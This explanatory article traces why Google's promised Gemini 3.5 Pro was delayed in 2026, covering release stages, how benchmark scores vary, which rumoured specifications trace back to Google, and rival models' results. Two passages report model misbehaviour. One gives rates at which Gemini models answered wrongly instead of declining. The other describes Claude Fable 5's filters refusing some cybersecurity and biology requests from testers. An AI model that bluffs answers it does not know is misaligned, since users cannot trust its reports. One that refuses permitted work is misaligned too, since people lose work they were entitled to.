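# Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026

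## Google's Pro and Flash models before May 2026

Gemini is a family of AI models developed by Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory. The models take in text, images, audio and video and write text, including computer code. On May 19, 2026, Google said that the family's next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would come out in June. It had still not shipped by early September, and in October Google released Gemini 4. In the meantime, leaks, rumours and several explanations for the delay circulated. Most of them depend on what a Pro model is, what counts as releasing one, and how much can be concluded from a test score.

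### The two tiers

Google sells its models in tiers. Pro models are larger, more capable and more expensive than Flash models, which are faster. Flash-Lite, the tier below Flash, is cheaper still. In its developer catalogue, Google recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro for complex tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for high-volume work that needs quick answers. Google does not publish the size of either model.

Customers who build on the models pay by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship in spring 2026, cost $2 per million tokens it read and $12 per million tokens it wrote, and more for very long inputs.

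The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had a window of 1 million tokens. According to Google's (2026) release log for developers, Gemini 1.5 Pro got a 2-million-token window in May 2024, at first for people on a waiting list and from late June for everyone. A later Pro model with a window of that size would have returned to what Google had already offered.

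Some Pro models also have an optional mode called Deep Think, in which the model uses more computation to reason before it answers. Google has released Deep Think on a separate schedule from the models. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, Google held Deep Think back for some weeks so that safety testers could try it first.

### From training to general availability

Training a model begins with pre-training, the largest stage, which produces the base model. Post-training then shapes the base model's skills and behaviour. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind pre-trained Gemini 3 Pro on web documents, code, images, audio and video. Post-training used sample instructions, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results.

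Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, while developing it. A company may test several checkpoints before it releases one, so someone who has tried an unreleased model may have used a version that will never be released to customers.

Gemini 3 Pro was a new model, not a modification of an earlier one, according to its model card. Three months later, Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.1 Pro on top of it, so a new version number doesn't always mean a new base model. The difference matters for any delay because developers can often fix a weakness in post-training with more post-training, but fixing one in the base model may require them to repeat pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage.

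Google DeepMind ran automatic and human evaluations throughout Gemini 3 Pro's training, had specialists from outside the development team look for weaknesses, and held ethics and safety reviews before release. Google's staff also use models internally, and a few outsiders get early access, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

In the public stages that follow, Google calls a model experimental when it wants quick feedback and does not think the model is fit for most production work. Developers can use a preview model in real products, usually for a fee, but often with tighter usage limits, and Google can retire it with two weeks' notice. A stable model usually does not change. In its log, Google equates the stable stage with general availability, when any customer can use the finished model.

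Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, and made it stable twelve weeks later, on June 17, after three preview versions. Google put Gemini 3 Pro into preview on November 18, 2025 and shut it down on March 9, 2026, and Google's log has no general-availability entry for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro entered preview on February 19, 2026. In the launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google said the preview was meant to "validate these updates" and that general availability would follow "soon". In October 2026 the catalogue still listed the model under a preview name.

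When Google gave a date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, eleven months had passed since it last made a Pro language model generally available. Few people cared in practice, because the preview of Gemini 3 Pro was open to everyone through the Gemini app from the first day. The press reported the preview as a release, which in most senses it was. Google could therefore have kept a promise to release a Pro model with a preview alone.

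Whether Google released Pro or Flash first varied by generation. In the 2.0 generation, Flash came first, and 2.0 Pro never got beyond an experimental version. Pro came first in the 2.5 and 3 generations, and 3 Flash followed a month after 3 Pro.

### How a benchmark score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A quiz may be marked against a list of correct answers. In agentic coding, a model plans, edits files, runs tools and corrects itself over many steps, and the finished work is usually marked by automatic checks. The score is normally the percentage of tasks that pass.

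Running such a test requires a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its commands, returns the results and decides when to stop. The tester must also choose how much reasoning to allow before an answer (Gemini 3.1 Pro has low, medium and high settings) and how many attempts to permit. "Pass@1" means one attempt per task, while "pass@8" means eight, with the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeds.

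In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model always solves 40, never solves another 40, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20 on any attempt.

- With one attempt per task it solves 40 plus about 10, and scores 50%.
- With eight attempts it almost certainly solves all 20 of the uncertain tasks at least once (the chance of failing one eight times running is 1 in 256), and scores 60%.
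- With one attempt, and a harness that stops too early for 10 of the tasks it would always have solved, it scores 40%.

The model is the same in all three cases. Chance also affects the score. With one attempt, a single run of this test would typically land about two points above or below 50. Averaging five runs cuts that variation to about one point, which is why careful testers repeat the smaller benchmarks.

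Published scores vary just as much. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer's text terminal. The model scored 64.7% with a standard harness called Terminus-2 and 77.3% with OpenAI's own Codex harness. Google's own score for Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark also changed, from 54.2% in November to 56.9% in February.

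Giving models access to tools can also reverse their ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 44.4% to 40.0% when neither had tools. When both could search the web and run code, Claude led by 53.1% to 51.4%.

On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% at $0.96 per task, while Deep Think, which uses more reasoning, scored 85% at $13.62, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

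Company score tables mix all of these choices. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the method notes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, reports most Gemini results as pass@1, and Google computed many of them itself. On one coding benchmark, it averaged five runs and used an internal version of its own harness. Competitors' figures mostly come from their own announcements, at their highest reasoning settings where available. The notes for Deep Think, also titled *Model Evaluation* (2026), include one physics test at pass@8 among results mostly from single attempts. Google disclosed all of this, and its rivals work in much the same way, but a gap of two or three points in such a table is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

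Benchmarks also change. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original version of a customer-service test and 71.8% on a cleaned-up version.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of two outside rankings often cited in accounts of Gemini 3.5 Pro, combines about ten benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmarks itself and replaces them as models outgrow them, so scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) vs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists it at 30 on a later version. The model had not got worse, since it scored 59% both times on SciCode, a benchmark included in both versions.

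Arena, formerly LMArena, asks visitors to pick the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, and those answers may not be the ones that pass an automatic check. The site also sometimes hosts unreleased models under other names, which feeds rumours.

### Where Google stood

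Expectations for Gemini 3 Pro were very high. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, described weeks of hints on social media and a model card that leaked on the morning of the launch. Goldman thought it was too early to tell whether the model would meet those expectations.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced Gemini 3 Pro in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The model topped LMArena with a rating of 1501 and also led its web development ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put it three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the firm's index of language models, which Google had never led before. Google had trailed OpenAI and Anthropic on many benchmarks for months before the release.

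Gemini 3 Pro held first place on two well-known tests of agentic coding for only about a week, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. The model was also expensive to run. On one test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed some of these problems in February 2026. The 88% figure on the knowledge test fell to 50%. The model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2, and cost less than half as much to run on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) called it the new leader in AI. The table compares some results from that month. The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis and the rest from Google DeepMind's model card.

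| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 53 | 51 |
| Cost of running the index | $892 | $2,486 | $2,304 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.1% | 68.8% | 52.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 harness | 68.5% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.0% |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, Elo) | 1317 | 1606 | 1462 |

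Newer models beat all of these scores within months. In the spring, Google ranked first overall, and its price was low for the performance. It was well behind on GDPval-AA, which tests models on professional work they carry out as agents. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 289 points means that Gemini 3.1 Pro would win about one comparison in six against Claude Opus 4.6.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on Artificial Analysis's separate coding index, which combines two automatically marked tests. *Gemini Takes the Lead* noted that it ranked only seventh for coding on Arena, where people vote. These results can both be right, because a model may be excellent at producing code that passes a fixed check and still write programs that people like less than a competitor's. But for a company that wants to sell coding tools to programmers, seventh place with users is the more worrying result.

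### Why coding mattered so much

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began as an employee's side project, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surprised by how eagerly its engineers took to it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Anthropic released it to the public in May 2025. In February 2026, the company said Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of January, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Businesses accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue.

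Anthropic's total revenue run rate reached $47 billion by late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, attributed the growth mainly to business customers and Claude Code. Agentic coding suits a company that charges by the token, because an agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

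A second motive was that a model that codes well can help build its successor, since AI companies write a lot of software. This seems to have mattered a lot at Google. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* relayed a report by The Information that Google DeepMind had formed a special team to improve Gemini at long programming tasks. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training for Gemini, led it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved, and told staff in a memo that they must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He also described better coding as a step toward AI that improves itself. According to the same account, Google formed the team partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better.

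That account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but a separate report supports it. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026), which drew on current and former employees and executives, described leaders worried about falling behind and an effort to bring some of the company's scattered coding projects under one name. It appeared on April 21, four weeks before Google's annual developer conference, I/O.

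## What Google announced on May 19, and what others added

At I/O on May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. It published test scores, a price and technical documentation for Flash, but only a few sentences about Pro. Within four weeks, websites were listing details of Pro that Google had not announced: a 2-million-token context window, a Deep Think mode, and a price of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Some also said that selected customers were already using Pro, which Google had not announced either.

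### Google's statements

Pichai (2026) discussed Pro in two sentences of *I/O 2026*, the edited transcript of the keynote. He said that Google was using the model internally, that it was "showing great improvements", and that it would come out the next month. In *Gemini 3.5*, the launch post for the new model family, Google wrote that it was "hard at work on 3.5 Pro" and looked forward to "rolling it out next month".

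Two Google Cloud executives repeated the date. Kurian (2026), who heads the division, wrote in *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* that Pro was "currently in testing". Two days later, Mowry (2026) wrote in *The top announcements for startups from Google I/O ‘26* that the news was a "pre-announcement" and called Pro "our flagship reasoning model".

None of the four statements specifies a context window, a Deep Think mode, a price or a benchmark score for Pro. Pichai mentions Deep Think once in his remarks, in a passage about tools for scientists. His published sentence about "great improvements" doesn't say what they are measured against. Business Insider, in a news report also titled *I/O 2026* (2026), took this to mean improvements on previous versions, but it could equally mean that the latest checkpoint of Pro was better than the one before.

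The edited transcript of the keynote omits the words people remembered. "I know you can't wait to get your hands on it," Pichai told the audience, according to the same news report. "Give us until next month to get it to you." The audience groaned. Many websites wrote that this "reportedly" happened, but *Google Delayed the Gemini 3.5 Pro AI Model* (2026), a Business Insider column, was written by an eyewitness.

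Pichai did not promise general availability. "Coming", "rolling out" and "get it to you" could all describe a public preview, which is how Google had launched its previous two Pro models. Other people added the promise of general availability in June in their articles.

Arab News' *Google doubles down on ‘AI for all’* (2026) gave a looser date, saying Pro was "due later this summer". Its reporter had attended Pichai's press briefing the day before the keynote. If somebody at Google used those words in the briefing, the company was less sure of June than Pichai sounded on stage. But the reporter didn't attribute them to anyone, and Google was promising several other products for "this summer" that day, so this may be a mix-up or a loose way of saying June.

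Some articles got all this right at the time. The day after the keynote, WaveSpeed's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Is Coming Next Month* (2026) listed Pro's context window, price, benchmark results and model ID as "Not disclosed". A week later, AI/ML API's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) still listed the context window as "Not officially confirmed" and called a thinking mode an open question. Both companies sell access to AI models, so they had a commercial incentive to promote a new one.

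### From a guess to a "confirmed" specification

The 2-million-token figure for Pro's context window was circulating by May 26. Ofox, another seller of model access, correctly noted in its forecast *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) that Google had given no specifications or price. Ofox reasoned that Pro would keep Flash's 1-million-token window or enlarge it, and wrote that, "if anything", readers should expect 2 million "as a marketing point".

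Two days later, Codersera's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a launch guide from a company that hires out software developers, said in its opening summary that Pro "targets" a 2-million-token window and Deep Think reasoning. But further down, it called the window "expected", said Deep Think was "almost certainly" coming, and told readers to wait for Google's model card. It cited no source for either feature. It also credited Pichai with the quoted phrase "previously needed Gemini Ultra", which is in none of Google's four statements. Codersera may have taken the window size from Ofox or made the same fairly obvious guess.

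News coverage followed on June 6 with Tech Times' *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Nears June Launch With 2 Million Token Context* (2026). Under the heading "What Google Has Promised", the reporter wrote that the company had "outlined an ambitious feature set" and listed the 2-million-token context window and Deep Think. For the window, the article linked to Codersera's guide. Tech Times advised readers to treat the specifications as a target until independent testers had tried the model, which warned that Google might not deliver the features but still assumed that Google had promised them.

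Four days later, *Google Puts Gemini 3.5 Pro Into Final Preview Stretch With 2M-Token Context* (2026), a briefing for developers, listed both features in a table headed "What the specs confirm" and cited Tech Times among its sources. The table appeared fifteen days after Ofox's guess, and none of these sources cited a new statement from Google.

AI Tools Insight (2026) went further and wrote in June that an official technical report and API documentation confirmed the window. It did not give the report's title. It also said that Google had not yet published the model's ID, the name programs use to call the model, which makes it unlikely that the API documentation existed.

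Later sources mostly repeated the claim without explaining how it originated. In *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), the course seller FindSkill warned that claims about hours of video came from commentary, not Google, but it repeated the window as fact, citing Tech Times and Codersera. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts, took both features as given when it asked what the model would cost, citing Tech Times among other sources.

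In July, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro曝200万Tokens上下文，前端部分AI测试赶超Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported the same two features as a leak, citing a user of the social network X. The user posted about six weeks after Ofox and Codersera and could have got both features from articles like theirs. The leak may therefore not be a second, independent source, though someone who had read Tech Times in June could easily have counted it as one.

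### Why people believed it

Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words and about twice the context window of Flash, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists as 1,048,576 tokens. With two million tokens, a lawyer could have loaded the full file of a large case into one request, or a programmer a large codebase, without first deciding which parts mattered.

According to Codersera, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on a test of retrieving details from texts of 128,000 tokens, but only about 26% on texts of 1 million. Doubling the context window would have done little to help the model find the right passage in long texts unless Google had also improved retrieval.

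The number was plausible because Google had offered it before, with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. But 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all had 1-million-token windows, so a forecast based on those models would have been 1 million again.

It was safer to predict that 3.5 Pro would eventually get a Deep Think mode, because earlier Pro models had one. Google announced the mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini 2.5*, a May 2025 post, describing it as an experimental mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it responds. Gemini 3 Pro also got a Deep Think mode.

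When Google announced Deep Think in its 2025 post, it named the mode and the model it belonged to, gave a score of 84.0% on a test of reasoning about images and text, and explained that trusted testers would get it first while safety evaluations continued. Google made no comparable announcement of Deep Think for 3.5 Pro in May 2026.

### The price of $15 and $60

The price is less well sourced than the window. Tech Times estimated that Pro would cost "roughly ten times" as much as Flash, which it said was the same ratio as in earlier generations. It put the price at about $15 per million tokens read and $60 per million written.

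The arithmetic is wrong. Willison's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives Flash's prices as $1.50 and $9, and ten times that is $15 and $90. The ratio is also wrong. Gemini 3 Flash launched at $0.50 and $3, according to AI World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash hits Frontier performance... and pricing* (2026), and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost four times as much, at $2 and $12. Four times the new Flash's prices would be $6 and $36, and even that assumes Google would keep the ratio after tripling the price of Flash.

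The odd pair of numbers may come from an error. In the week after I/O, TokenKarma's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Brings 3x Price Hike Despite Performance Gains* (2026) gave $15 and $60 as the price of Flash, citing unnamed "early reports". Another writer may have seen those figures, known they were far too high for Flash, assumed they were for Pro, and noticed that $15 is ten times $1.50. This would explain both the $60 and the supposed ratio, but no link or citation shows that it happened.

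Tech Times also thought the price would be competitive. But Codersera listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. Pro would therefore have cost three times as much as either for input and at least twice as much for output. Filling the rumoured context window once would have cost $30.

Other guesses were far lower. Codersera expected $2 to $3 for input and $12 to $18 for output, and Ofox thought $3 and $18 most likely. AI Tools Insight accepted the tenfold ratio and correctly calculated an output price of up to $90. On July 21, Kharisma (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.5 Pro pricing* that the model still had no price because it had not shipped.

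### The "limited Vertex preview"

Codersera's guide also claimed that Pro was already in "limited preview" for selected business customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building with AI models, and that some people at I/O had received access on the spot. It named no customers and gave no source. A day earlier, AI/ML API had written that Pro was available only inside Google. Tech Times repeated Codersera's claim, and the June 10 briefing added that "several teams" had been running Pro since late May, without naming any.

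This is the only addition that could be consistent with Google's statements. Kurian wrote that Pro was "currently in testing" but didn't say who was testing it. In the next paragraph, he wrote that organizations in several industries had helped Google check the Gemini 3.5 models on their own systems. Some of those organizations could have had early access to Pro, as outside testers had with earlier models. The examples in the launch post don't settle this, because every one that names a specific model is about Flash. A few customers could have been using Pro under confidentiality agreements without the public knowing.

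A private test like that would still be very different from what readers came to believe. By July 5, Noqta's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a programming guide, was offering to show developers how to use the model on Vertex AI "today". A day earlier, a post on mejba.me (2026) had complained that Google's official page had no model card, evaluations or confirmed price, but still repeated the claims about the window, Deep Think and the preview.

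In August, FutureSearch reported that 3.5 Pro was missing from Google's public model catalogue, its pricing page and Google Cloud's lists of available and preview models. Google DeepMind's page for the model still listed it as coming soon. The missing entries mean that three months after I/O, Google had still not published the details that many articles called confirmed. Google could have been running a private preview, which it would have no reason to list.

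### Why Flash came first

Pichai gave no reason on stage for holding Pro back, and Google did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Many people had expected Pro at I/O, so the press called its absence a delay. Neither of Business Insider's two articles cites an earlier release date from Google.

Business Insider's columnist offered the most developed explanation in May, calling it a theory. He or she suggested that Google was holding Pro back to improve its coding with data from Flash. Flash now powered Antigravity, Google's coding service, and programmers' daily use would produce a lot of data about what worked. For example, if an engineer started a project and suddenly stopped, there was probably something wrong with the model's output. Google could turn such signals into rewards and penalties for training Pro, "likely through reinforcement learning". Coding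 suits this method because it is fairly easy to tell whether code works.

Pichai's published remarks support part of the theory. Google's staff had been using Flash with Antigravity, and the company's internal developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. Pichai said this had created "a powerful feedback loop helping us improve 3.5". So Google was learning from how people used the model, but the users he described were its own employees, and he did not say that the results went into Pro.

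The timing counts against the rest. In the six weeks from May 19 to the end of June, Google would have had to collect feedback from outside programmers, train Pro on it, test the result and finish its safety reviews. That might have been enough time for a last round of post-training, but it seems unlikely that a company would hold back a finished flagship from its biggest event of the year for so little.

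M.G. Siegler, who writes about technology at Spyglass, gave a simpler explanation, that Pro "seemingly just isn't ready". WaveSpeed and AI/ML API speculated that Google was still working on hard reasoning and long texts, where Flash had scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these explanations were outsiders' inferences. The explanation that the model was unfinished requires the fewest assumptions and fits Google's own phrases "hard at work" and "in testing".

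The table sorts the claims about Pro by source. "Untraceable" means that nobody who made the claim gave a source leading back to Google.

| Claim about Gemini 3.5 Pro | Status | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Release in June | Stated by Google | All four statements, as "next month" |
| In use inside Google | Stated by Google | Pichai and the launch post |
| "Great improvements" | Stated by Google | Pichai, without figures |
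| Release "later this summer" | Reported after a press briefing | Arab News, attributed to nobody |
| General availability in June | Untraceable | Codersera, then Tech Times |
| 2-million-token window | Untraceable | A guess by Ofox, a "target" at Codersera |
| Deep Think mode | Untraceable | Codersera, then Tech Times |
| $15 and $60 per million tokens | Untraceable | An estimate by Tech Times |
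| Preview for Vertex AI customers | Untraceable | Codersera, with no customer named |
| Training on feedback from Flash users | Untraceable | A theory at Business Insider |

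## What published tests showed in May and June 2026

Flash was the only Gemini 3.5 model Google had released by the end of June, so every published score for the new family was for this smaller model. Flash did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the older flagship, on most agentic tasks, but worse on hard academic questions, visual puzzles and factual knowledge. It was barely better than 3.1 Pro at repairing real software, where it trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by nine points. Three weeks after I/O, Anthropic released a model that was far ahead of all three in coding.

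### Google's comparison with its rivals

Google DeepMind's model card for Flash lists the model's scores next to those of 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two smaller models. The table's last column shows who computed each score, according to the card's method notes.

| Test | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Who computed the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.2% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% | Google for Flash, a public leaderboard for the rest |
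| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.1% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% | Each company for its own models |
| MCP Atlas | 83.6% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 75.3% | Scale AI's leaderboard |
| OSWorld-Verified | 78.4% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 78.7% | Each company for its own models |
| Finance Agent v2 | 57.9% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% | Vals AI's leaderboard |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1656 | 1314 | 1753 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 84.2% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 84.1% | Google, except for Opus 4.7 |
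| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | 77.3% | 84.9% | 59.3% | 94.8% | Google for all four |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 41.4% | Each company for its own models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.1% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% | ARC Prize |

Terminal-Bench tests a model's work in a text terminal. *Claude Opus 4.8 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) notes that the problems in SWE-Bench Pro come from actively maintained software projects and need changes to several files. MCP Atlas tests jobs that take several steps and use outside tools. The model reaches these tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

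In OSWorld-Verified, the model operates a desktop computer, and Google allowed it up to 100 steps per task. Finance Agent tests financial analysis, and CharXiv tests reading complex charts. In MRCR, a long text contains eight similar passages, and the model has to reproduce the right one.

The card gives thirteen results for both Flash and 3.1 Pro, including a few not in the table, and Flash was ahead on ten of them. Its biggest gains were on professional work. It led by 342 Elo points on GDPval-AA, the test on which Google had trailed badly in February. A gap of that size means Flash would win about seven in eight comparisons with 3.1 Pro.

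Outside organizations ran GDPval-AA, Finance Agent and MCP Atlas for all four models, so those gains don't rest on Google's word alone. The scores that Google computed call for a bit more caution. Google's launch post described Flash as "leading in multimodal understanding" based on its 84.2% on CharXiv, but GPT-5.5 scored 84.1% and Google computed both numbers, so the result is a tie.

Terminal-Bench scores depend heavily on the harness. All those in the table use Terminus 2, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but OpenAI's customers mostly don't use it. With OpenAI's own Codex software, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, according to a table in R&D World (2026), so its lead over Flash could be two points or seven, depending on which harness GPT-5.5 uses. Flash might also have scored higher with Google's own software.

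Each company ran SWE-Bench Pro with its own setup. Different software could explain some of Opus 4.7's nine-point lead over Flash, but probably not all of it. Flash's 0.9-point lead over 3.1 Pro is too small to be meaningful.

### Where the older Pro model was still better

Flash scored lower than 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and on finding passages in texts of 128,000 tokens. On texts of 1 million tokens, both did poorly, with Flash scoring 26.6% and 3.1 Pro 26.3%.

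Flash also trailed 3.1 Pro in independent testing of factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, awards points for correct answers and deducts them for wrong ones. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, lists scores of 23 for Flash, 33 for 3.1 Pro and 26 for Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis found that when Flash didn't know an answer, it guessed wrongly 61% of the time instead of declining. That rate was much lower than the previous Flash model's 92% but higher than 3.1 Pro's 50%.

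This is roughly what one would expect from a smaller model with good training for agents. Larger models tend to hold more facts, and no amount of practice with tools will supply a fact that the model never learned. (With a search engine it can look the fact up, which is one reason that Flash could do well on office work anyway.)

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, two points below 3.1 Pro. Buntz (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scores within two points of Anthropic's flagship* that Opus 4.7 scored two points higher than Flash and GPT-5.5 scored five points higher. Artificial Analysis changed the index on June 16, and Flash scores 50 on the new version.

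Flash was the fastest model near its level, at more than 280 tokens per second. Running the whole index on Flash cost $1,552, 75% more than on 3.1 Pro, even though Flash is cheaper per token. Artificial Analysis traced much of the increase in cost over the previous Flash model to the number of turns Flash took in agentic tests. An agent typically rereads the earlier steps at each turn, and Google charges for those tokens.

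Flash led on one demanding independent test, APEX-Agents-AA, made up of long tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt, ahead of GPT-5.5 in second place with 37.7%. Mercor, which makes the test, got a similar result in its own runs. Its *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reported 49.6% for Flash and 42.5% for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8.

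### Votes and Android tasks

On May 24, five days after its release, Flash ranked ninth for text in Arena's blind votes. Within the text ranking, it was first in mathematics and 31st in coding. It was tenth in the separate web development ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models held the top three places in both the text and web rankings.

The low rank of 31st is weak evidence about agentic coding, because Arena's text contest compares answers in a chat, where nobody sees the model work through a large program for an hour. The rank does show that people who asked coding questions preferred the answers of thirty other models, some of them older and cheaper. Google had the same problem with 3.1 Pro in February.

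The most awkward result for Google came from Android Bench, its own test of how well AI models code for Android. The test has 100 tasks, and Google averages each model's results over several runs. In the June 9 ranking, 3.5 Flash came sixth with 63.7%, behind 3.1 Pro at 72.4%. It also used almost five times as many tokens as 3.1 Pro, took longer, and cost three times as much per run, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash lands on Google's Android coding rankings*. Android Authority's *Google's Android coding tests reveal an unexpected Gemini 3.5 Flash weakness* called it "a pricey downgrade" for Android developers and raised the question of whether 3.5 Pro would do better.

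Then Google changed the test software and ran all the models again. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) has both sets of scores:

| Android Bench | June 9 | July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.0% | 62.5% |

*Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android* (Lopez-Latorre, 2026) called this "a minor shift in scoring". It was minor for some models, but Flash's deficit against 3.1 Pro shrank from 8.7 points to 2.6, Flash overtook Opus 4.7, and the older Gemini 3 Flash gained more than 20 points. Even in June, Google's margins of error for Flash (56.3% to 70.7%) and 3.1 Pro (65.2% to 79.0%) overlapped. The difference in cost was more reliable than the difference in scores. In July, a run with Flash cost $165.60, almost twice as much as with 3.1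 Pro and more than with any other model on the list.

The June headlines reported the numbers correctly but overstated what they showed. Flash cost more than 3.1 Pro and was probably no better at Android work, but it was not much worse when tested with different software.

### Anthropic moved ahead in June

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, nine days after Flash. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 64.3% for Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*.

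Claude Fable 5 followed on June 9 and was a much bigger improvement. Anthropic priced it at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported its SWE-Bench Pro score as 80.3%. R&D World's table, which draws on Anthropic's technical report, lists 80.3% for Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model, and 80.0% for Fable 5. With either score, Fable 5 was about 25 points ahead of Flash.

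| Coding test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Best Gemini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% | 55.1% (3.5 Flash) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% (Codex) | 76.2% (3.5 Flash) |
| FrontierCode | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% | – |
| APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 45.3% | 40.8% | – |

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, sets difficult tasks whose solutions must also meet the standards of well-maintained production code. Mercor's APEX-SWE tests how well models connect software systems and find faults in them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) called the model's result the largest jump between successive frontier releases that Mercor had recorded on the test. The margin of error, about six points for each model, is too small to explain a 20-point lead.

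Fable 5's published scores may understate the ability of the underlying model. Its filters pick out requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers them instead. Mythos 5, which lacks some of the filters, scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, almost four points more than Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, testers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface had these requests refused unless they switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Some testers counted those refusals as failures.

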